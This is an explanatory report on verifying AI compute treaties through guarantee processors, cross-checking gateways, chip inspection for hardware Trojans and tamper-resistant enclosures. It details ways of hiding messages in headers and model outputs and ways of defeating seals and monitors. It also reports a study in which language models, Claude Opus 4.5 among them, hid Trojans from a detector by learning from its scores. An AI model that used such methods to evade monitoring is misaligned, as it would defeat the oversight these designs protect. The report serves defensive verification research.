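A published design can still contain a weakness that its designers put there on purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. It therefore proposes that experts from rival states justify every design choice to each other, which makes it harder to hide an ulterior motive. If that isn't enough, the states could design the processor together from scratch. Joint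 design may be most necessary for the enclosure, because mathematical proofs of correctness are much harder to apply to physical defences than to software or logic circuits.

If rival blocs can't cooperate even that far, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be little use without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as the blocs don't collude. Aarne and Petrie think the security hardware might then cost 10% of the price of the AI chip instead of 5%.

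But the parties would still need an enclosure that they all trust, to protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

Locking down after every mismatch would also disrupt honest users. Suppose each processor makes one random error in 200,000 hours. A pair would then disagree about once every 100,000 hours, and a site with 100,000 pairs would have about one lockdown an hour. Petrie and Aarne note that a device with three processors could follow the majority.

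A trusted design is useful only if the factory builds it faithfully. For the factory, Aarne and Petrie propose:

- equipment that needs an international representative's approval to make any other chip
- cameras, and staff from each major bloc on site
- independent testing of every processor, with chips assigned to test facilities at random
- tamper-evident packaging between facilities
- extensive testing of a random sample, perhaps one finished device in 1,000, including detailed imaging of the chip.

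The formula for random challenges also applies to sampling devices. If an attacker gets 1,000 altered devices through production and inspectors sample one device in 1,000, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one altered device. If only one device is altered, the chance is 0.1%.

Different violations require different numbers of compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie expect that secretly training a large model would take many, while stealing a powerful model might take only one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against hidden training but almost none against theft. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random. If 1,000 devices in a million are altered and a customer receives 20,000, about 20 of those will be altered, which is too few for a large training run but more than enough to steal a model.

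The processor also has to be built in time to be useful. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimate that building it into the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier work. They therefore favour putting it in the network card, which other companies could replace without redesigning the AI chip. However, an attacker may find an add-on easier to disconnect or deceive than a circuit on the chip itself.

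Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. Engineers would then have to manufacture it, and red teams and outside auditors would have to test it. Among other things, they would need to test whether an operator could feed the processor false data when it reads the AI chip's memory. The reads may pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

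### Avoiding shared trust

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway so that the prover and the verifier never have to trust the same processor. Each side brings its own processor and uses optical splitters to observe what the other side's processor sends. The two sides can agree on a splitter more easily than on a processor. Manufacturers make the simplest kind of splitter by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, and Cankaya argues that both sides can check the result with a microscope.

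The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. When the data centre sends out an answer to a user, the process works like this:

1. The parties have already prepared a supply of random numbers. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Only then do both reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them.
2. A component called a warden overwrites every part of the packet header that the sender could have chosen freely. It uses the shared random numbers, or zeros for padding, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.
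3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. The verifier's hash processor computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends it out over a separate fibre.
5. A device belonging to the prover receives the hash and retransmits it at a set time. This removes any hidden signal in the timing or the light.
6. A splitter sends a copy of the retransmitted hash back to the verifier's hash processor, which checks that the prover's device hasn't changed it.
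7. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so that the prover can recompute and compare the hashes.

The first step works like a coin flip between people in different cities. If the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the combined number is 1101, with a 1 wherever their digits differ. The result is unpredictable as long as one party chooses at random. Without the hashes, whoever revealed their number last could choose it to get any result they wanted.

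The warden needs these numbers because small choices in a header can carry a message. A sender can transmit one bit per connection by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. A fixed rule for filling the fields would close this channel, but predictable values would let attackers hijack connections. If either party picked the values alone, it could hide messages in them.

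Each part that could cheat has another party checking it:

| Part | How it might cheat | How the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hash processor | Sends secrets instead of hashes | The prover's recomputed hashes don't match |
| Prover's retransmitter | Changes or drops hashes | The copy returned to the hash processor differs |
| Either side's random-number device | Changes its number after seeing the other's | The number doesn't match its earlier hash |
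| Warden | Leaves a message in a header | Both sides see a value that differs from the agreed one |

A correct hash can still leak information if the data behind it is easy to guess. Language models choose from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a specialised chip computing 200 trillion hashes a second could try about $5.2\times10^{20}$ possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, the chip could recover sequences of almost seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or computing each hash over many packets. For certification, the prover therefore has to check how much data each hash covers as well as whether the hashes are correct.

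The prover might also hide messages in the AI's answers by choosing between nearly equivalent tokens, which is possible if reruns don't have to match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The gateway therefore controls the headers much better than the content, and preventing leaks through the content depends on making reruns exact.

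Cankaya's wider system applies the same principle to evaluating the evidence. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each put a computer in an isolated room at the data centre. The computers would receive the same records and rerun the same work, and no result would leave the room unless all three agreed. Each party could use fast commercial AI chips for the reruns without trusting them. A small, trusted controller would give the chips the inputs but not the prover's declared result, so a compromised chip couldn't simply copy it.

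### What remains to be tested, and which approach asks for less

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues say it needs to be tested empirically and attacked by specialists in cybersecurity and physical security. A software simulation they mention ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built a warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable switch, but Cankaya knows of none hardwired into an FPGA, which he expects a treaty would require. In his overview, he says the redundancy architecture also "needs engineering validation and red-teaming".

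For a first demonstration, Cankaya and colleagues suggest one server that answers requests, an FPGA-based gateway and one server that checks the records. They expect this to take a small team a few months. The testers could then make each part in the table cheat and see whether the other side notices. They should also run the gateway without any cheating for long enough to learn how often its parts disagree by accident.

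Cankaya's main argument against a shared processor is that nobody can prove it has no hidden changes. Researchers have made Trojans by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. Even a sound hash processor would depend on the signal-processing chip that turns light into bits. Cross-checking needs no such proof, because a hidden change does harm only when it affects what a device sends, which the other party can check. If a prover disabled the verifier's hash processor, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped unless the prover also forged plausible ones. The parts for cross-checking are already on sale, so he hopes it can be deployed within months.

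The FlexHEG researchers can reply that the gateway covers much less than a guarantee processor, which could measure and block work at each chip and would stay with the chip if it were moved. The gateway doesn't directly reveal hidden work, and it is useless if the prover has any other way to communicate. Cankaya's system therefore depends on continuous monitoring of the building, which would include radio emissions. States that refuse such intrusive monitoring might prefer sealed chips, even if certifying them takes years.

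The two approaches overlap more than this dispute suggests, since Aarne and Petrie's paired processors also rely on rivals checking each other's outputs. In practice, they differ in what the parties must jointly protect. With FlexHEG, the parties must protect the enclosure and usually the factory, while with the gateway they must protect the fibres, the splitters and the building around them, which inspectors can revisit after installation. For a first agreement about a few known data centres, the gateway seems easier to validate, because the parties can test it by making it fail and don't have to certify a chip factory first. An agreement that had to limit what chips do anywhere in the world would need something closer to FlexHEG.

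Cross-checking works only if the processors don't share a flaw. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable bug, the chance that both do is only 0.01%, and the attacker would still need the two bugs to produce the same false output. But if both run the same faulty software library, a single bug can defeat the comparison. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to use different suppliers and share as little code as possible. Testers should look for flaws common to both, since an attacker could build a replica of the system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably.

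If the verifier's processor detects an altered hash, it needs a way to raise an alarm that the prover can't block, but the alarm could itself leak secrets. Cankaya lists the design of a secure alarm channel as an open question. Deliberate errors can also leak secrets, because a device can send one bit each time by either failing or working normally. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults, with an investigation if a device exceeds it.

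## Can inspection find a hidden change in the electronics?

Even a party that brings its own processor has usually bought it from a company that relies on someone else's factory, so it may want to check its own hardware for a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit. The other party will want to check it too. A Trojan in a network tap could make the tap skip certain traffic, leak a secret key or stop working on command.

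### Where a Trojan can enter

A chip begins as code that describes what the circuit should do. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and then into a layout file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from this file, and an assembly company puts it in a package. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) treat every contact between the design and an outside party, tool or purchased circuit block as a possible weakness.

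Inspectors often compare a finished chip with its layout file, but this helps only if the Trojan entered after the designers finished the file:

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Would comparing the chip with its layout file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The code, or the software that processes it | No, because the file contains the Trojan too |
| Purchased circuit blocks | The supplier's code | No, for the same reason |
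| Fabrication | Gates, wiring or the chemical treatment of the silicon | Often for gates and wiring, rarely for chemical treatment |
| Packaging | The piece of silicon inside the package | Yes, if inspectors open finished packages |
| Delivery | The whole device | Yes, if inspectors take their samples after delivery |

Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a single change at the design, foundry or packaging stage can spread through a whole production run. Editing thousands of chips one by one would be far too expensive. But when the whole run is affected, inspectors could find the Trojan by opening any one chip, if they can recognise it. They would have to rely on random selection to find a chip that somebody swapped during delivery.

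According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory by January 2023. This isn't very reassuring, because a successful Trojan would be hard to notice.

### Why ordinary tests miss Trojans

Manufacturers test whether a chip performs its intended functions, but a Trojan can leave those functions unchanged until a rare event triggers it. For example, a Trojan in a tap might activate only when one field of a packet contains a particular value. A 32-bit field has about 4.3 billion possible values. A tester filling a 400-gigabit link with random packets, at 33 million a second, would send the right value after about two minutes on average. With a 64-bit field, it would take more than 17,000 years.

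A trigger could also depend on elapsed time or a sequence of events. Even if the tester happens to trigger the Trojan, its effect may be something the test doesn't measure, such as a faint radio signal.

### What each method needs and what it destroys

| Method | What inspectors need | Effect on the chip | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal proof | The complete design and a list of properties to check | None | Later changes, and properties missing from the list |
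| Functional and electrical tests | A working chip and the correct results | None | Trojans with rare triggers |
| Comparison with a trusted sample | A chip they know to be sound | None | Changes smaller than the normal variation between chips |
| X-ray tomography | A particle accelerator as the X-ray source | None | Any chip they can't take to such a facility |
| Infrared imaging | An infrared camera and light source | None | Details too small for infrared light to resolve |
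| Electron microscopy | The layout file, a specialised laboratory and many hours of work | Destroys it | Design-stage Trojans, and changes that look the same |

In a formal proof, software shows mathematically that a design has a certain property for every possible input, so a rare trigger doesn't help the attacker. For a tap, the property might be that the hash depends only on the packet's contents. A related technique, equivalence checking, shows that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically, so engineers can use it to check that the list of gates matches the code they reviewed. Both techniques check only the design, not the manufactured chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues found no established formal process for ensuring that hardware remains trustworthy throughout the supply chain.

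A design check can also be very narrow. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration commands and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator. The command format has no field for the sender's privileges, so the researchers tested whether the module would accept commands from anyone. In simulation, it accepted all 31 test commands and forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator. The other command had an address that didn't belong to any part.

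This is a possible unintended weakness rather than a Trojan. It matters only if untrusted software can reach the module in a finished product, which the simulation didn't cover. To clear the whole accelerator, reviewers would have to ask many such questions about every module and about how the modules interact.

Inspectors can check a chip without understanding its design by comparing it with one they trust. They measure how much power each chip draws or how quickly signals pass through it, then look for differences. But chips of the same model vary slightly, and the inspectors have to obtain a trusted chip first. They could measure several chips, dismantle them to check for Trojans, and keep the measurements from the sound ones as a reference. Comparing new chips only with each other would not reveal a Trojan that affects the entire production run.

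### Comparing chips with their layout files

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested inspection by electron microscope in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, named by feature size: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). A red team introduced differences between the chips and their layout files, and a blue team tried to find them. The published data pair images of the chips with modified layout files, so the red team changed only the files. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the chip and the file differ either way.

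The relevant changes involved standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform a simple operation, such as reversing a signal. A foundry offers a library of these cells, and a chip contains many copies of each. The blue team imaged the chips from the back, where vias (vertical metal connections) appear as bright dots. Its software compared each cell with an example of the type listed in the layout file, first by overall appearance and then, if necessary, by the pattern of vias.

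Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, using a method of their own. They give these results for the six cells that the red team replaced in each generation:

| Generation | Original method: found / missed | Original method: false alarms | New method: found / missed | New method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 / 0 | 136 | 6 / 0 | 30 |
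| 65 nm | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 / 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 / 0 | 11 | 6 / 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 / 3 | 343 | 6 / 0 | 91 |

The original method found 21 of the 24 replaced cells and raised 496 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by hand. Electronics For You, a trade publication, reports that the team examined more than 1.5 million cells, so the method raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. The new method found all 24 replaced cells but raised thousands of false alarms on the 65 nm images because it misidentified bright flaws as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using it together with matching by overall appearance, which works better on those images.

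Six cells per generation is a small test. A method that misses 39% of such replacements would still find all six about 5% of the time. However, a Trojan usually involves several cells, and inspectors need to find only one. If they miss each cell independently with probability $m$, a Trojan made of $k$ replaced cells goes undetected with probability $m^k$. At the original method's 50% miss rate on the 28 nm chip, a two-cell Trojan would go undetected 25% of the time and a ten-cell Trojan 0.1% of the time.

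This calculation assumes that the attacker picks cells without considering their appearance, as the red team did. An attacker who knows how the inspection works would pick replacements that look like the originals.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues examined how many such replacements exist. They combined up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared every pair of types with the same width but different operations. They scored each pair by the share of vias that line up, so two cells with 12 of 16 vias matching would score 0.75.

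The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations, but 0.50 for 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions".

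Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether inspection worked worse at 28 nm because the images were poorer or because the cells were more alike. The new analysis suggests that both contributed. Better images would reduce the errors, but two cells whose vias are in the same places look the same even in a perfect image of the vias. Imaging the chip from the front could distinguish some pairs, though probably not the inversions.

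Dorschel and colleagues designed two versions of a small open-source processor to find out whether a few such swaps could do real damage. Swapping three cells in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from reaching protected data. They simulated the altered designs and used the existing images to judge what an inspector would see, but did not manufacture either chip. A tester who tried to access protected data would notice this Trojan immediately. Hiding it behind a rare trigger would require many more swaps, which would give inspectors more chances to find one unless every replacement looked like the cell it replaced.

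Designers can largely prevent this attack by avoiding cells that have a lookalike. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues had to exclude nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. The cell library needs to be checked only once, so avoiding these cells is a sensible requirement for any new chip the parties commission for verification, though it can't help with existing chips.

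### Changes to the silicon itself

Foundries dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that an attacker can change what a circuit does by altering only the doping. The vias and wires stay where the layout file puts them, so neither version of the image comparison would reveal the change. Dorschel and colleagues add that such changes can evade electrical tests.

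Some electron microscope techniques make differences in doping visible, as Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues demonstrated in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. Inspectors could reserve these techniques for the most sensitive parts, such as the circuit that stores a tap's private key.

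An attacker needs influence over the manufacturing process to alter the doping, but one person who can edit the layout file on its way to the foundry, or after it arrives, can swap cells. The foundry will then make the altered chip in the usual way. Parties who can't afford dopant imaging can still protect the file with digital signatures, restricted access and a log of every change. Dorschel and colleagues would put these controls in place before any technical checks.

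### Automated detectors and attackers who adapt

Inspecting a chip under a microscope doesn't help find a Trojan that is already in the design, and human reviewers can't read millions of lines of circuit code with equal care. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to recognise Trojans in the code. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one of these networks in *TrojanGYM* against attackers who could learn from its results.

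Sreekumar and colleagues first improved an existing detector. The original was trained on only 23 public designs and found none of 14 Trojans that language models had written for an earlier study. The new version was trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 altered ones, and it found seven of the 14. It consists of four networks and flags a design if any of them does, which should also increase false alarms. They give no false-alarm rate for clean designs.

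Four language models then tried to insert four types of Trojan into four circuits: a memory, an encryption circuit, a serial link and a processor. Each altered design had to compile and pass the circuit's normal tests. When the detector flagged a design, the model received the detector's scores and could try again, with a limit of four attempts in total.

On the first attempt, 12.5% of the 64 combinations produced a working Trojan that evaded the detector. After four attempts, 36% had. For the most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose from 12.5% to 68.75% (11 of 16).

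Sreekumar and colleagues describe the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but this includes designs that didn't compile or failed the normal tests, which made up about 40% of all combinations. About 60% of the rest evaded the detector. Four of Claude Opus 4.5's designs failed in these ways, and the detector caught only one of its 12 working Trojans. The circuits were small and the attackers had unusually detailed feedback, but an attacker with a copy of the detector would have the same feedback. A verifier can use such a detector to choose which code to review first, but should not treat a clean result as evidence that the code is safe.

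### Combining the methods

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey threats and countermeasures from chip design through manufacturing, with agreements on AI in mind. They conclude that no single technique gives sufficient protection, so they recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets, because chip companies keep their processes secret.

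Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey in support of their gateway, point out that a software update cannot fix a malicious circuit block, altered doping or a swapped piece of silicon once the chip is in use.

Layers help only if they cover different gaps. Reviewing the code and imaging the chip complement each other, because the first covers what the file should contain and the second covers whether the chip matches the file. Adding a second image comparison that also relies on vias would contribute much less. For a complete argument that an installed chip is sound, the parties need evidence for four separate claims:

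- The design code contains no Trojan.
- The layout file matches the code.
- The chips that inspectors opened match the layout file.
- The installed chip is the same as the ones they opened.

### A simple tap and a modern AI accelerator

The first claim is easiest to support for a tap built on an FPGA, the kind of programmable chip that Cankaya proposed for computing hashes. The tap's function is simple and has an exact public definition. Both parties can read the code, prove that the hashing circuit follows the standard, and check that the configuration loaded into the FPGA matches the code. They must also check the software that produces the configuration, for example by comparing its output with the code.

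The FPGA itself is harder to check. Its manufacturer may refuse to release the layout file, leaving inspectors nothing to compare their images against. They could instead compare the many repeated blocks inside one chip with each other to find any that differ. This wouldn't work for parts that occur only once, or for a change made to every copy of a block. None of the image comparisons described here covered chips below 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike in newer generations. An FPGA fast enough for the link may come from one of those generations.

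Inspection can therefore support a strong claim about the tap's configuration but a weaker one about its chip. If the prover can recompute every hash, as in the gateway design, it would detect a Trojan that falsifies hashes while the tap is in use. Inspectors could then concentrate on Trojans that leak secrets by other routes or shut the tap down.

All four claims are much harder to support for a modern AI accelerator. Its maker keeps most of the design secret, so outside reviewers can't check the code. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers and features only nanometres across, and warn that scanning even a random sample may not expose a Trojan in time. If a chip had a billion cells and the false-alarm rate stayed at one in 3,000, inspectors would have to check about 330,000 alarms for each chip they opened.

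Inspectors can still test narrower claims about an accelerator, such as how fast it is and how much data it can transfer. Understating either would leave room for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's performance with that of known devices for an approximate check. For a precise check, inspectors could scan an opened chip to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle, then measure its clock speed separately. Counting arithmetic units should be much easier than checking every cell, because each unit contains many cells and an accelerator repeats the same unit many times.

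## How is resistance to tampering tested?

Opening a sample of chips shows whether the supplier delivered sound devices. After installation, though, a device may spend months in a building the prover controls, where someone could open its enclosure, alter its contents and close it again. Testers hire people to try this to find out how hard it would be, which security specialists call a vulnerability assessment.

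### How a vulnerability assessment works

Much of the public experience comes from seals, which record that someone has opened a container but aren't meant to prevent this. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that attacked hundreds of seals. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the same seal or a fake, without being detected. Cutting the seal off without replacing it doesn't count, because the next inspector will see that it is gone.

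For an enclosure around an AI server, the parties would first have to agree on the conditions of the test:

- The attackers play the operator of the data centre, perhaps with help from its government.
- They get as much time as a real operator would have. If inspectors visit once a month and nobody watches in between, that is a month.
- They know the design. Johnston advises testers to assume this, because secrecy doesn't last.
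- They get spare enclosures to dismantle and practise on, since a real prover could probably obtain some.
- An attack succeeds if an inspector who follows the normal procedure doesn't notice it.

Inspectors should examine a mixture of attacked and untouched enclosures without knowing which is which. If every enclosure had been attacked, an inspector who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describes a trial in which his team forged ancient clay seals and asked volunteers to pick out the fakes. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. They tended to call too many seals fake, although they knew that most were genuine.

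The Los Alamos team worked in 12 steps. It first learned how people actually used the device by talking to junior staff as well as managers and manufacturers. The team then collected ideas for attacks, including absurd ones, ranked them, partly developed the best and devised countermeasures. In the last four steps, it perfected the attacks, demonstrated them, tested them rigorously and did the same for the countermeasures. Clients rarely paid for these last steps, which were expensive and made managers uncomfortable by proving that the weaknesses were real. As a result, many clients had no evidence that their repairs worked.

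Johnston says that a seal can't pass a vulnerability assessment, just as a person can't pass an IQ test. Every device has weaknesses, so he considers an assessment that finds none worthless. The statistics for random faults don't help either, because attackers learn from each attempt. A device that survives 299 identical trials probably fails less than 1% of the time, but an attacker might fail 299 times and then find a method that works every time.

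### Scores and standards

Assessors can still compare attacks by the effort they require. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, gives each attack points for five kinds of effort. This table scores two invented attacks on the general version of its scale:

| What the attack requires | Quick attack by a technician | Long attack by a state laboratory that controls the building |
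|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Access to the device | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 |
| Total | 5 | 41 |

For the highest rating, a product has to withstand every attack that needs fewer than 25 points. The certificate doesn't cover the second attack, which needs 41. A state could carry out that attack, but the laboratory that evaluates the product probably couldn't spend years looking for it.

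A rating also depends on who the attacker is. Suppose the easiest attack on a certified device scores 26, of which 10 points reflect difficult access. For a prover who keeps the device in its own building, access is easy, and the same attack scores 16 or 17. A verifier therefore needs to see the breakdown of the points and recalculate them for an attacker who owns the site.

FIPS 140-3, a US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical security:

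| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, for example from seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of a breach from any direction, followed by erasure of the keys |

A device can meet the Level 2 requirement with a seal, even though Johnston's team defeated every seal it studied. Levels 3 and 4 are more relevant when the prover has plenty of time, but erasing a key in response to tampering protects only the key. To guard against a prover who disconnects a monitor and runs hidden work on the chip, the device must also disable the chip or alert the verifier.

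AI models could make both schemes' assumptions out of date by reducing the time and skill an attack needs. An attack that takes an expert three months scores 16 points for those two factors. If an AI model enabled a proficient technician to do it in one month, the attack would score 7. In the *TrojanGYM* experiments, language models got better at hiding circuit changes from a detector within four attempts. Those experiments involved only design code, so they don't show how much AI would help someone open an enclosure, which also takes access, equipment and manual skill. A sensible precaution would be to give the red team the best models available and repeat the assessment when better ones appear.

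### What happened to the seals

By 2006, Johnston's team had studied 244 seal designs in detail. They ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices differed by a factor of 10,000. Forty-six were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. The team defeated all 244, using tools and skills that almost anyone could acquire. Johnston gives these results:

| | Average | Median |
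|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for people who had practised, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gives a median cost of 9 cents for further attacks, which makes no practical difference.

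A seal's price was a poor guide to its security. On average, each extra dollar delayed the attacker by 0.3 seconds. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because they had more parts to attack. Inspectors also trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged. They could make the same mistake with a compute monitor that reports its condition to a screen in another country.

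According to Johnston, about 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Most of these changed how people used the seal, not the seal itself. For example, inspectors could compare each seal with a genuine one, and users could destroy old seals so that nobody could take parts from them. An enclosure's security can therefore depend on who inspects it, so a test should cover the whole procedure, from delivery to disposal.

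Inspectors also need training in the particular attacks they might face. At a conference in 2006, about 70 specialists in tamper detection examined packages of food and medicine, some of which a student on Johnston's team had opened using simple methods. The specialists did no better than chance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals to show whether anyone has opened containers of nuclear material between inspections. Nuclear Engineering International describes the agency's standard metal seal, a coin-sized copper and brass device that closes around the ends of a wire loop. The agency records unique marks inside each seal before issuing it. Inspectors later remove the seal and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record to check whether the seal has been substituted. This takes time because the seal has to travel.

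The IAEA needs people to attack its seals to learn how easily someone could open and reclose them. Johnston and Warner list the agency among their team's sponsors, though they don't say which seals it asked them to study. According to DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the agency is concerned that someone could bypass and repair its seals, or counterfeit them. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes one response from Sandia National Laboratories, a container filled with pieces of material that turn brown if someone tries to tamper with it. This should make damage harder to hide, but outsiders would have to try to repair or copy the container to find out how much harder.

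An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove that evidence. Johnston instead proposes storing a secret value in the seal at the start and erasing it as soon as the seal detects an intrusion. To hide the break-in, the intruder would have to supply the erased value. With a two-byte value, one guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

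A monitor could use the same principle to report that all is well, by sending the verifier a short secret value at intervals. If the prover blocked these messages, the verifier would treat their absence as an alarm. This would help with the alarm channel that Cankaya left as an open question, though broken devices would also stop sending messages. Attackers could also try to avoid the sensor, so the seal's security still depends on what the sensor can detect.

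### Enclosures for AI hardware

The enclosure around a guarantee processor could respond to tampering by either leaving a trace or disabling the AI chip. Disabling the chip doesn't require an inspector to notice the tampering, but Petrie and Aarne point out that the enclosure must react before the attacker can stop it. Its sensors also need a battery in case someone cuts the power.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a device that derives a secret key from its own enclosure. It measures a physical property of the walls, such as the electrical behaviour of an embedded mesh, and calculates the key from the result. Damaging the wall changes the measurement, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign statements with it. This works without a battery, but calculating the key might take seconds, while powered sensors can respond in about a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining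 the two.

Fitting any of these around an AI chip is difficult because a modern chip can give off 1,200 W of heat. Air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, and every opening is a possible way in. A red team should attack the enclosure with its cooling installed, because a metal box without openings would be much easier to protect.

A prover could disguise tampering as a repair, so Petrie and Aarne want the project to test maintenance procedures as well. A large enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is quicker to design and install than one around each chip. But if a rack holds 72 GPUs and each runs for 200,000 hours between failures on average, one will fail about every four months. Someone must then open the enclosure or leave the rack running with fewer GPUs.

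An enclosure that destroys the chip also needs long tests without any attacker. If each enclosure triggered by mistake once in a million hours, a site with 100,000 of them would lose a chip every ten hours on average. Testers should expose the sensors to heat, vibration and power cuts to measure how often false triggers occur, because an operator who kept losing expensive chips would soon ask for less sensitive sensors.

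Among products that outsiders have tested, the closest to compute-monitoring hardware are devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

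The cost of defeating each enclosure matters more than whether an attack is possible. If each took $10,000 of work to defeat, tampering with 10,000 of them for a hidden training run would cost $100 million and involve many people, but stealing a model might require defeating only one. Assessors should therefore report the cost of the first success separately from the cost of each further one, as Johnston did.

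Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can defeat some older seals, but argue that a prover would struggle to do so across much of a data centre without detection. Judging by the Los Alamos figures, the seals would add little to that difficulty. At the median time of 43 seconds each, one practised person could defeat 10,000 seals in 119 hours. Changing the hardware behind them would take longer, but most of the protection would have to come from guards, inspectors and cameras that might detect the work. For the same reason, Cankaya doesn't rely only on seals or signing keys to defend against tampering.

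Enclosures designed for AI hardware have much less evidence behind them:

- The FlexHEG enclosure is a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods of tamper evidence would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want outside red teams to attack the result.
- TamperSec, a company, is developing an enclosure for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite it as Happel (2026), which is the company's website and not a published study. In a job advert for the company, jonathan h writes that the product prevents even nanometre-sized changes to AI chips, but gives no test results.
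- *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a device that sends radio waves around the inside of an enclosure and raises an alarm if the pattern of reflections changes. Petrie and Aarne note that its designers had tested it only with metal probes.

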